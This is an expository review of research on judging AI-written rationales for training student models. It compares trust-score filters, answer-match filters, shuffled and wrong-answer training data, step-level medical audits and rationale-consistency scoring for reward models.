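- *LLM agreement.* Another model, Qwen3-32B, receives the patent, the classes and the rationale, and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5.

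The trust score is the average of the three. Patents below a threshold drop out of training, and the rest count in proportion to their score:

total loss = sum of (trust score × label loss) over the patents that remain

The student in this design never learns to write a rationale. The rationale only determines how much its patent counts in training.

Yoo and colleagues report two versions of F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing classes. Micro-F1 pools all the class assignments, so common classes dominate it, while macro-F1 gives every class equal weight. The student model in every row is Qwen3-0.6B.

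| Training method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no trust scores | 0.821 | 0.401 |
| Trust score above 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 |
| Trust score above 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 |
| Trust score above 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 |
| All rationales as training text, unfiltered | 0.942 | 0.401 |
| Rationales filtered by majority vote on the label | 0.932 | 0.354 |
| Rationales filtered by an LLM judge | 0.893 | 0.355 |

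The combined score helped a great deal on common classes. The strictest threshold gave the best micro-F1 but lowered macro-F1 from its peak of 0.462, which Yoo and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful examples from rare classes. Filtering only on a judge's rating, or only on agreement among the teacher's own answers, was worse than not filtering. Leaving class alignment out of the trust score reduced micro-F1 to 0.797, below the result for labels only.

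The paper's headline 38.7% gain in macro-F1 comes from comparing a 3-billion-parameter student (0.556) with 0.6-billion-parameter baselines (0.401). When the students are the same size and use the same threshold, macro-F1 improves by 0.003.

Three annotators with experience in patent examination also rated 1,000 of the rationales for logic, fit with the class and plausibility. Their agreement was moderate (alpha 0.641). The trust score correlated with their average rating at 0.685, compared with 0.528 for the LLM judge alone. But some of the related figures look wrong. Self-consistency and class alignment correlate with the human ratings at 0.623 and 0.612 separately, but supposedly at only 0.584 together. A plain average of two scores cannot correlate less with the human ratings than either score does alone.

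The trust score could also miss a vacuous rationale. A text that paraphrases the class definition and ignores the patent would score very well on class alignment, and probably on self-consistency too. Only the LLM judge compares the rationale with the patent, and its rating has little effect on the score. As the paper describes the calculation, the judge's lowest rating becomes 0.73 and its highest 0.99, so its rating can change the average by less than 0.09.

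### Filtering rationales for safety models

Developers of guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, have started filtering rationales because they often train on long reasoning from a strong teacher model. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of Nvidia gave DeepSeek-R1 a safety policy, a conversation and the correct harm labels, and had it reason about why the labels applied. They read 100 of the results and found that many were repetitive, were far too long or mentioned the correct label. Mentioning the label is a form of label leakage caused by showing the teacher the answer. A student model that copies it learns to refer to a label that it will not have in use.

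The researchers turned these observations into filters. Pattern-matching rules searched for label leakage and signs of overthinking, another program counted repeated phrases, and an LLM judge assessed quality. The researchers then regenerated the reasoning and went through further rounds of reading and filtering. This procedure uses people and programs for what each does well. People found faults that nobody had specified in advance, and the programs then searched the whole set for them.

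A student model trained on the filtered reasoning reached an average F1 of 0.841 on safety benchmarks, compared with 0.832 for one trained on labels alone. This comparison shows that including the reasoning helped, but not how much filtering contributed. Sreedhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyze whether the reasoning was correct.

They also found that a student trained on only 5,000 examples did as well as one trained on the full set, scoring 0.842. This weakens the argument from scale, because double human review of 5,000 items at OMIBench's price would cost $25,000, which some developers could afford. Automatic checks would still be useful for choosing the 5,000.

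Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, go beyond label support. They observed that a guardrail model may recognize a harmful request in its reasoning and still output "safe", or may block a message for reasons that have no basis in the policy. To build better training data, they gave DeepSeek-R1 a written policy with 25 risk categories, an input and the correct decision, and asked for a rationale. An evaluating model then scored each rationale in two ways. *Decision entailment* is whether the decision follows from the rationale. *Policy grounding* is whether the rationale identifies the relevant rule and applies it correctly to the input. The filter uses a weighted average:

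consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

Rationales that score below a threshold are discarded. A generic rationale should score low on policy grounding even if it agrees with the decision. A rationale that cites the invented suspensions should also score low, provided the evaluating model compares it with the comment, which the model receives as input for this score.

The researchers tested what happened to a student with 7 billion parameters when they removed either part of the filter.

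| Filter | F1 on harmful prompts | F1 on harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 81.58 | 81.65 |
| Without decision entailment | 80.88 | 80.98 |
| Without policy grounding | 79.90 | 80.09 |

Both parts of the filter helped a little, but in this experiment removing policy grounding hurt the results more than twice as much as removing decision entailment, the check that a rationale supports its label. Wang and colleagues also report that filtering made the students' own rationales more consistent, but they measured consistency with the same score they had used to select the training data, so some improvement was to be expected. They acknowledge that their evaluating model may be biased and call for broader checks by people.

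### False claims and wrong labels

Here is how each check should treat the four rationales for the rental comment, all of them stored with the label "hateful".

| Check | Sound | Vacuous | Invented fact | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-match filter | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Entailment judge without the comment | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Fail |
| Plain label recovery | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
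| RORA | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Policy grounding | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the judge compares it with the comment | Fail |

The invented suspensions pass every check that tests only label support. A better measure of label support would not change that, because it would still not test whether a claim is true. The REV and RORA papers both say that their scores do not measure factual accuracy.

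Label support also doesn't show whether the label is right. Chen and colleagues used REV to score the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote before answering CommonsenseQA questions. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% against 77%), but its reasoning had a slightly higher average score (0.99 against 0.92). Within each model, the reasoning behind wrong answers scored about as well as the reasoning behind right ones. Similarly, in the SMARTER results, more than 96% of the explanations supported their labels, but the models trained on 256 examples per class reached a macro-F1 of only 0.59 to 0.69 on the labels.

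Nghiem and colleagues deliberately produced convincing rationales for wrong labels. For each training post, they had the model explain the correct label and every incorrect one, then trained it to prefer the explanation for the correct label. This improved classification in nearly all their tests. It worked because they already knew which label was correct. An entailment check on the explanations could not have identified the correct label, since a good argument for a wrong label also passes.

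When the stored label is wrong, the checks select for rationales that support the error. If annotators had marked the rental comment "not hateful" by accident, the answer-match filter would delete the sound rationale, while the one about a landlord's ordinary worry would pass every check of label support and enter the training set.

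## The case for judging rationales by the trained student's accuracy

A developer who trains a student on the moderation dataset wants it to label new comments correctly, and the rationales are only a means to that end. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should test a set of rationales by training a student on them and measuring its accuracy on unseen examples. A student may learn something useful from rationales that annotators reject and nothing from ones they like.

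A rating of a rationale's text is a guess about whether it will help a student learn, and training the student tests that guess. Ratings can be a poor guide to the student's accuracy. In the patent study by Yoo and colleagues, a student trained on rationales filtered by an LLM judge's rating performed worse than one trained on all of them.

### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained students only on rationales that an answer-match filter would have deleted. They drew 3,000 problems from a mathematics collection and had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, write 16 solutions to each. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and sorted the solutions into 22,222 with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They then trained one copy of each student on the right-answer solutions and another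 on the wrong-answer solutions.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests under the standard training loss. Each student attempted every problem 16 times.

| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
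| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with a second loss function. Across both loss functions, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups differed by about one point on average, and the students trained on wrong answers sometimes scored higher.

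The pattern was similar with other teachers. When Google's Gemma3-12B wrote the solutions, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.5% after training on right answers and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. The gap was wider (46.5% against 44.4%) when Qwen3-4B wrote in its "thinking" mode, which produces much longer solutions.

These results suggest that developers who discard wrong solutions may be wasting data. A student trained on only 512 right solutions averaged 20.4% on the mathematics tests, and adding five wrong solutions for each right one raised its score to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew. The comparison does not show that wrong solutions are as useful as additional right ones, because the mixed set was also six times as large.

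### The behavioral hypothesis

Yu and colleagues explain the results with their "behavioral hypothesis". They distinguish the facts in a solution, such as intermediate calculations, from the behavior it demonstrates, such as breaking a problem into parts and completing a derivation. They propose that students mainly learn the behavior and use it to organize knowledge they already have.

One of their examples is a long product of fractions in which most numerators cancel against the next denominator. The wrong solution starts counting at 2 rather than 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. It still shows the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them correctly, so a student could learn the method from either solution.

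Two experiments support the hypothesis. In the first, the researchers tested students on their training problems. Training on wrong solutions raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on these problems from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. A student that had memorized the wrong solutions would have repeated their answers and scored close to zero.

The second experiment used problems that the student could already solve. The researchers gave two larger students, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, eight attempts at each problem. For each student, they kept the problems it answered correctly at least seven times, which left 444 for the smaller model and 643 for the larger. They then collected many solutions to each problem to make the training sets about as large as before. Both students improved on the mathematics tests almost as much as they did after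 training on 3,000 random problems. They cannot have gained much from learning answers they could already work out, but the solutions may still have taught them techniques that apply to other problems.

The scores over repeated attempts support the same conclusion. Before training, the smallest student succeeded in only 16.0% of its attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems, but solved 80.4% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. After training on wrong solutions, it succeeded in 54.2% of attempts and solved 87.3% of the problems at least once. Most of the improvement was in how reliably it solved problems it could already solve sometimes.

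This makes it risky to apply the result to a student that has to learn something new. A small model may already be able to cancel fractions, but it cannot have learned the moderation site's rule about calls to exclude people because of their origin. If the rationales misstate the rule, the student has no correct version to use instead.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

The experiment sorted solutions by their final answers, so it did not vary the correctness of the steps. A solution with twenty sound steps and one arithmetic error was labeled wrong, and a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning was labeled right. Nobody measured how many false steps each set contained. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the wrong solutions were nearly correct, and they limit their conclusion to local errors rather than a complete collapse of the reasoning.

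The two sets also differed in difficulty and size. Problems that Qwen3-4B usually failed contributed mostly wrong solutions, so the set of wrong solutions must have leaned toward harder problems. It was also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the damage from the errors.

Wrong answers may also do less harm in mathematics than in most tasks. Each problem has its own answer, so a collection of wrong ones contains no simple rule for the student to learn. In a dataset with only the labels "hateful" and "not hateful", every wrong label is the opposite of the right one, so a student trained only on wrong labels would probably learn to reverse its verdicts. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that every step of a rationale has to be correct, but not a reason to stop checking labels in a classification dataset.

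### Faulty rationales in other tasks

Training on faulty rationales had improved student models before. In 2023, Zhou, Zhang and Tan described *FLamE*, a method in which GPT-3 writes explanations for natural language inference and a smaller model trains on them. The smaller model's accuracy improved, although human raters found that most of the explanations did not adequately justify the label.

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) wanted vision-language models to make the same choices as people who see pictures of three objects and pick the odd one out. They used 4.7 million human judgments to estimate which of 66 properties, such as "metallic" or "food-related", had mattered most to each choice. A language model then wrote a comparison of the objects in terms of that property, and a program added the human choice at the end.

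Some of the resulting rationales are plainly bad. In one example, the objects are a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank, and the property is "food-related". According to the rationale, a piggy bank might hold savings for buying bacon, but neither the piggy bank nor the corset has much to do with food. That makes bacon the odd one out, yet the next sentence gives the corset as the clear answer. An entailment check ought to reject this rationale.

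The researchers had a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rate a random sample of the rationales. It rated 93% as basing the comparison on the given property, but only 73% as factually correct and 70% as logically valid. Training on the unfiltered set still raised a 4-billion-parameter student's agreement with human choices from 53.4% to 56.8%. When another model rewrote all the rationales, the share rated factually correct rose to 81%, but the student did no better (56.5%).

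E and colleagues argue that each example was still based on a real human choice and the property behind it, even where the wording was poor. Their additional runs are consistent with this. A different student did not improve when trained on the human choices alone (56.2%, against 56.6% before training), but reached 59.3% with the rationales. For the 4-billion-parameter student, generic rationales not built around the property lowered agreement to 47.6%, and naming the property in place of a rationale lowered it to 42.8%.

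So the content of the rationales mattered in this task. The students apparently needed text that discussed the right property, and 93% of the rationales did. Human auditors using that criterion would have approved the set, but they would have rejected almost a third of the rationales if they had required valid logic. The researchers did not train a student on only the valid rationales, and such a student might have done even better.

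### Shuffled rationales

In 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues went further. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B, the correct answer to each question and had it write a rationale for that answer. They then randomly shuffled the words of each rationale, so that no argument remained, and trained the students on the result.

The table compares the results for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, where it had scored 63.1% without rationales.

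| Rationale | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Words shuffled | 34.6% | 69.6% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy only slightly when the rationale came after the label, and the results were similar for the two other students and on the two other question sets. Since a shuffled rationale contains no argument, the students must have gained from something else, such as the association between a question and certain words. When the rationale came first, the student had to produce a jumble of words before answering, and its accuracy fell far below what it achieved with no rationale.

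The researchers also masked random words in the rationales. When the rationale came after the label, students kept some benefit until more than about 60% of the words were masked. When the rationale came first, masking 60% of the words made students perform worse than those trained on labels alone.

A small selection of words from the rationale was enough to produce the whole benefit. Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each word of the rationale influenced the predicted answer, and kept only the most influential. With these words placed after the label, GPT-2 scored 71.3%, slightly better than with the full rationale, and shuffling them made almost no difference (71.2%). Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method for comparing word meanings, brought hardly any improvement (63.8%).

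These results show that a gain in the student's accuracy is not evidence that the student learned to reason, or that the rationales contained any reasoning to learn. The students were small and their tasks were multiple-choice questions, so order may still matter in a long mathematical solution.

### Rationales that lower accuracy

Rationales can also pass a quality check and still make the student worse. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* describes 252,507 Chinese rationales that Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo wrote for 34 datasets, which cover tasks such as sorting texts by topic or identifying a writer's stance.

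Before generating the collection, the researchers had two annotators compare prompts by scoring sampled rationales from 1 to 5 for conciseness, comprehensiveness, logical coherence, and accuracy to the input and label. (The main text gives the sample as 100 rationales, the appendix as 50.) The annotators also scored how varied the rationales were as a group.

Showing the teacher the correct label improved the scores considerably, while showing it a wrong label lowered them. For example, when the label wrongly marked "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" as different questions, the teacher wrote that they asked for the same information but that the wording might matter in some broader context. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt, a common practice, made the rationales longer and more alike. Adding written criteria for each label made them more thorough but also more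 alike. The final prompts therefore always included the label, never included worked examples, and included the criteria for only 20% of the items.

The researchers applied an answer-match filter to the generated rationales. Annotators also rewrote rationales that argued backwards from the answer, with phrases such as "supports the given label". They found about 50 of these in a set of 10,000.

The researchers then trained Qwen1.5 students of several sizes in different formats. The scores are averages over five tasks.

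| Training format | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rationale first | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label first | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples, one shared loss | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only training with separate losses for the rationale and the label beat training on labels alone at every size. The researchers attribute this to the length of the rationales. An ordinary loss averages over all the words in a batch, so a long rationale counts for far more than a one-word label, and the student learns the label poorly. Separate losses prevent this, and the best results mostly came from weighting the two equally.

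Judged by the smallest student's accuracy, the same rationales would be harmful in the label-first format (5.3 points below labels alone) and useful with separate losses (3.6 points above). The rationales also looked more valuable on tasks absent from training. On unfamiliar reading comprehension tasks, the smallest student scored 39.4% after training with separate losses and 28.2% after training on labels alone.

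Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, likewise found that rationales helped on some of 18 tasks and hurt on others. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and Llama-2-7B trained on 20,000 examples per task that had passed an answer-match filter. Compared with training on labels alone, rationale-first training raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four arithmetic problem sets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

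A quality check had not detected this. GPT-4o read 360 of the rationales, 20 from each task, and judged only one unhelpful for reaching the correct answer, and a human reader then overruled that judgment. But the check was lenient, because the filter had already ensured that every rationale ended in the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right on 60% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 30 points. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common as the student's answer, and counted the share of samples that agreed with it as the student's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

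calibration error = Σ (share of questions in group *m*) × |accuracy in group *m* − average confidence in group *m*|

The ten groups divide the questions by confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average error was 0.506 after training on labels alone and 0.059 after training with rationales.

The student was better calibrated with rationales on 12 of the 18 tasks. Since accuracy fell on 11, the student must have become less accurate but better calibrated on at least five. On those tasks, a developer who sends uncertain cases to human moderators might prefer the rationales, while one who acts on every label automatically would not. Judging rationales by the student therefore still requires deciding how the student will be used.

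### Control runs

When accuracy changes after rationales are added, the cause could be their content, the training format or the extra text. An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematical solutions, one short and simple, the other long and complex, using two loss functions. The standard loss makes a large correction wherever the student assigned a very low probability to the word in the training solution, and the alternative makes a smaller one.

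| Training set | Standard loss | Alternative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple solutions, 426 tokens on average | 19.9% | 33.9% |
| Complex solutions, 9,062 tokens on average | 46.4% | 17.0% |

A developer using the standard loss would conclude that the complex solutions were much better, and one using the alternative would conclude the reverse. Smaller choices also affect the result. Zhu and colleagues searched for better training settings on one of the tasks where rationales lowered accuracy, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and reduced the drop from 9.2 points to 4.7.

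A developer can separate some of these causes with control runs that each change one property of the rationales. For the rental comment, the developer could keep the labels, format and settings the same and train more students on the following texts.

| Training text | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| The label alone | Whether rationales help at all |
| Meaningless placeholders, as many as the rationale has words | The effect of extra length |
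| The words of the sound rationale, shuffled | The effect of word order, and so of the argument |
| A sound rationale for a different "hateful" comment | The effect of discussing this particular comment |
| The sound rationale with one false step added | The effect of correctness |

Zhu and colleagues ran the placeholder control on three tasks, with the placeholders before the label. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone, so neither the format nor the extra length had caused the harm, and they conclude that the meaning of the rationales did. However, placeholders are easy to produce, whereas a student writing a real rationale can make a mistake that leads it to the wrong label. In 100 cases where only the student trained with rationales was wrong, 75% of its rationales contained bad or irrelevant reasoning. The harm may therefore have come from the difficulty of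 writing rationales, even if the training rationales were sound.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried different numbers of placeholders with GPT-2. Accuracy peaked at about 11 placeholders and never reached the level achieved with real rationales. Some of the benefit of rationales in their experiments could therefore have come from length alone, but not all of it.

Only the last control in the table would answer an auditor's question about correctness. It requires pairs of rationales for the same item, with the same label and nearly the same wording, where only one rationale in each pair contains an error. Yu and colleagues' comparison lacks this pairing, since their two sets also differ in final answers and difficulty.

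Control runs take a lot of compute, because each one means training another student, and preferably several, to average out random variation. Small effects are also hard to detect, because on a test set of 1,000 comments, a student whose true accuracy is 84% will usually score between about 82% and 86%. A training run also gives only one score for the whole set of rationales, so the developer cannot use it to identify which of the 20,000 to repair.

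The test also depends on whether its labels are correct. If annotators made the same mistakes in the test set as in the training set, a student that learned those mistakes would score higher. Accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the student's own rationales. A student trained on texts like the one with the invented suspensions could label nearly every comment correctly and still falsely tell users they had been suspended twice.

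## The case for checking each step of the reasoning

Supporters of step-level audits argue that a false step in a rationale does harm even when the answer is right, because people use the rationale as well as the label. A moderator may rely on it when deciding an appeal, and a doctor may act on a single sentence of it. Developers also train later models on it, so a false claim can spread from one model to the next.

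In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant errors in medical rationales. One altered rationale cites an invented blood test, and two later steps rely on it, yet the rationale still ends in the correct diagnosis. An answer-match filter would keep it, and a physician reading it might believe that someone had run the test.

A step-level audit judges each step of a rationale separately. In the rationale with the invented suspensions, the claim about the writer's record would fail, while the statement that he urges landlords to refuse immigrants would pass. The developer could then remove the failed claim and keep the rest.

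### More right answers, more false steps

The main evidence for checking each step comes from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a student model with 8 billion parameters, on rationales that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept only rationales that reached the right answer. They tested the student on 1,273 questions before and after training.

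| | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | |
| Accuracy, one greedy answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | |
| Steps judged false | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

After training, the student did better on the usual measures, with more right answers and confidence that matched its accuracy more closely. But the share of false steps in its rationales rose from under a third to half.

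For these figures, a program took the first of the student's 64 rationales for each question and split it at every numbered line, or into paragraphs if it had no numbered list. It dropped headings and short fragments and kept at most 12 steps. An LLM judge, Kimi-K2.6, then received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, without the rest of the rationale, so that a plausible overall argument would not lead it to overlook a false step. The judge was instructed to ignore tone and confidence and to mark the step "correct", "error" or "uncertain" on its medical content alone.

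step error rate = errors / (errors + correct steps)

After training, the judge counted 4,113 errors and 4,058 correct steps. The 791 uncertain ones do not enter the rate.

Accuracy could rise while the steps got worse because the student needed only a few more votes for the right option, and no medical claim in the rationale had to become more accurate. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones, and in 123 of these the right option had already been the student's second most common answer. In a 500-question subset that the researchers examined this way, step errors rose by 10.9 points on the questions where the right option had been second.

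Filtering out rationales with wrong answers would have left many errors in place. On the 784 questions where the audited rationale reached the right answer both before and after training, the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Filtering helps somewhat, since rationales with wrong answers contained even more errors. But a developer who used the trained student to teach another model would still pass on many false claims, even after keeping only the rationales with right answers.

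The teacher's rationales had fewer errors than the student's before training, so an audit of the teacher's text alone would not have predicted the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. If so, developers need to audit the student's rationales as well as the ones it trained on.

The training method matters too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a student in training always continues the teacher's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. They therefore gave each word of the teacher's text a weight:

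weight = student's probability / (student's probability + teacher's probability)

This training method gives little weight to words that the student would hardly ever write. The researchers compared it with standard training on the same teacher rationales, using only problems that both students answered correctly. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-5.4 mini judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the standard student's solutions and 11% of the other student's. On MATH, the figures were 20% and 7%. Some of the false steps in a student's rationales may therefore come from the training method rather than the teacher's rationales.

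### Other judges and a clinician

Jiang and colleagues repeated the medical audit with two smaller judges on 500 of the questions.

| Judge | Step errors before training | Step errors after training | Steps marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 9% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 61–69% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 67–76% |

All three judges found more errors after training, but their error counts differ widely. GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B agreed only moderately on the steps where both gave a definite verdict (kappa 0.434). On the steps where they did agree, the increase was 9.8 points. They left most steps undecided, which weakens their support for the finding. If every uncertain step counts as correct, the increase shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B and 0.25 for Hunyuan-A13B. For Kimi-K2.6 it stays at about 18 points however the uncertain steps are counted,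 so the size of the effect depends on that one judge.

The researchers also tested whether the judge was reacting to something other than medical errors. In one control, Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the untrained student's steps as flowing prose and the trained student's as a numbered outline, and the gap in error rates remained. In another, it judged the steps without seeing the correct answer. The error rate still rose, from 28.8% for the untrained student to 46.2% for the trained one. But in steps weighing possible diagnoses, it rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, compared with 31.1% to 61.8% when the judge saw the answer. The larger increase is therefore doubtful, because a judge that knows the answer may mark a reasonable suggestion as false when it turns out not to be the diagnosis.

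A clinical expert then assessed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. After weighting to match the full set, the estimated error rates were 27.4% before training, 40.7% after it and 2.4% for the teacher. Reassuringly, the judge had ranked the three sources in the same order. But the sample is small. If 50 steps came from each source, the margin of error on the 13-point increase after training would be about 18 points either way for a simple random sample. Because only one clinician assessed the steps, it is also unknown whether a second would have agreed.

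### Where the pattern stops

The researchers tried other students and other subjects. Accuracy in this table is for a single answer to each question.

| Student and test | Accuracy, before → after | Step errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
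| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Larger students showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Mistral-7B did not, because it started with so many wrong answers and false steps that the teacher's rationales reduced both. On ARC-Challenge, where the rationales are short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate hardly changed. Errors increased in mathematics, but the teacher's own steps there were wrong more often than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%), so Jiang and colleagues do not count this as a repeat of the medical result.

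The study concludes that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the rationale unchecked and the student model is fluent enough to imitate an expert. Moderation seems to meet the first condition, since the label "hateful" is one word and the rationale may make several claims about the comment, its writer and the site's rule, but the study did not test this.

### Reasoning that a program can check exactly

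Medical audits depend on a fallible judge. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which a program tracks every quantity and what it depends on.

One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and the marsh has 3 more manatees than that, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, again 21. The solution adds glands and ilea to get the organs per manatee, then multiplies by the number of manatees. (All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16, and the final answer is 14.)

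The checker first parses the solution. It then confirms that every quantity is defined before it is used, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct and that the last step answers the question. Suppose a solution should add the number of glands to the number of ilea, but adds the number of manatees instead. If there happen to be 21 glands and 21 manatees, the sum is still correct, but the checker rejects the step because it uses the wrong input.

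The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers with invalid reasoning | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of that invalid reasoning with no fault in form or arithmetic | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

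As the problems grew larger than those in training, a right answer became weaker evidence of valid reasoning. At 23 operations, a reader who checked only the arithmetic would also have accepted about half of the invalid solutions. Nearly all the rest were too garbled for the program to parse.

The experiment also shows that a student model can closely copy faults in its training text. When the researchers scrambled the first 10% of the sentences in each training solution, the model learned to begin its own solutions with similarly scrambled text. None of its solutions passed the checker, yet at 23 operations it gave slightly more right answers than the model trained on clean text (60.1% against 58.0%). A developer who judged the training text by the student's accuracy would have missed the scrambling.

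Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to large models, since their model was tiny and was given only artificial problems. But much stronger models also make false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step.

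### Comparing a model's reasons with human ones

Moderation rationales have no exact checker, but people can write down the reasons that should appear in them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* for reward models, which compare or score answers so that developers can train other models to answer better. Many reward models now write out reasons before giving a verdict.

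The researchers started from a dataset in which experts had chosen the better of two responses and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons and left out vague ones. The model under test then picked a response and listed its own reasons, and a second model matched the two lists. Each of the tested model's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single broad remark could not earn credit for several. For each example, the score is:

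rationale consistency = total of the match scores / number of human reasons

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the expert. The expert gave four reasons, including that the other response exceeded the length limit and didn't name the product. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters".

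Even the strongest of 19 models recovered under 40% of the human reasons on average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The score also understates a model's quality if it gives good reasons that the expert did not think of. But this method can show that a rationale omits something important, which a judge who sees one step at a time cannot do.

Wang and colleagues next trained reward models in two ways. One rewarded only the right verdict. The other multiplied that reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the human ones, so a right verdict with no matching reason earned nothing.

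| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks, 14-billion-parameter model | | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| The same, 30-billion-parameter model | | 80.3% | 84.6% |

The improvement in consistency is unsurprising, because the researchers trained for it. The benchmark results are more informative, since those tests score only the verdict. They suggest that supervising the reasons can improve the answers too, at least for models whose task is to judge. Rewarding only the reasons was not enough, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

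### The cost of expert judgment

Checking steps takes much longer than checking answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built from solutions to difficult mathematics problems, required more than 500 hours of human work for step-by-step annotation and review. Zheng and colleagues employed 86 physicians to review almost 15,000 items. When two physicians independently marked the same 5,763 steps, their verdicts matched on 84.7% (kappa 0.69).

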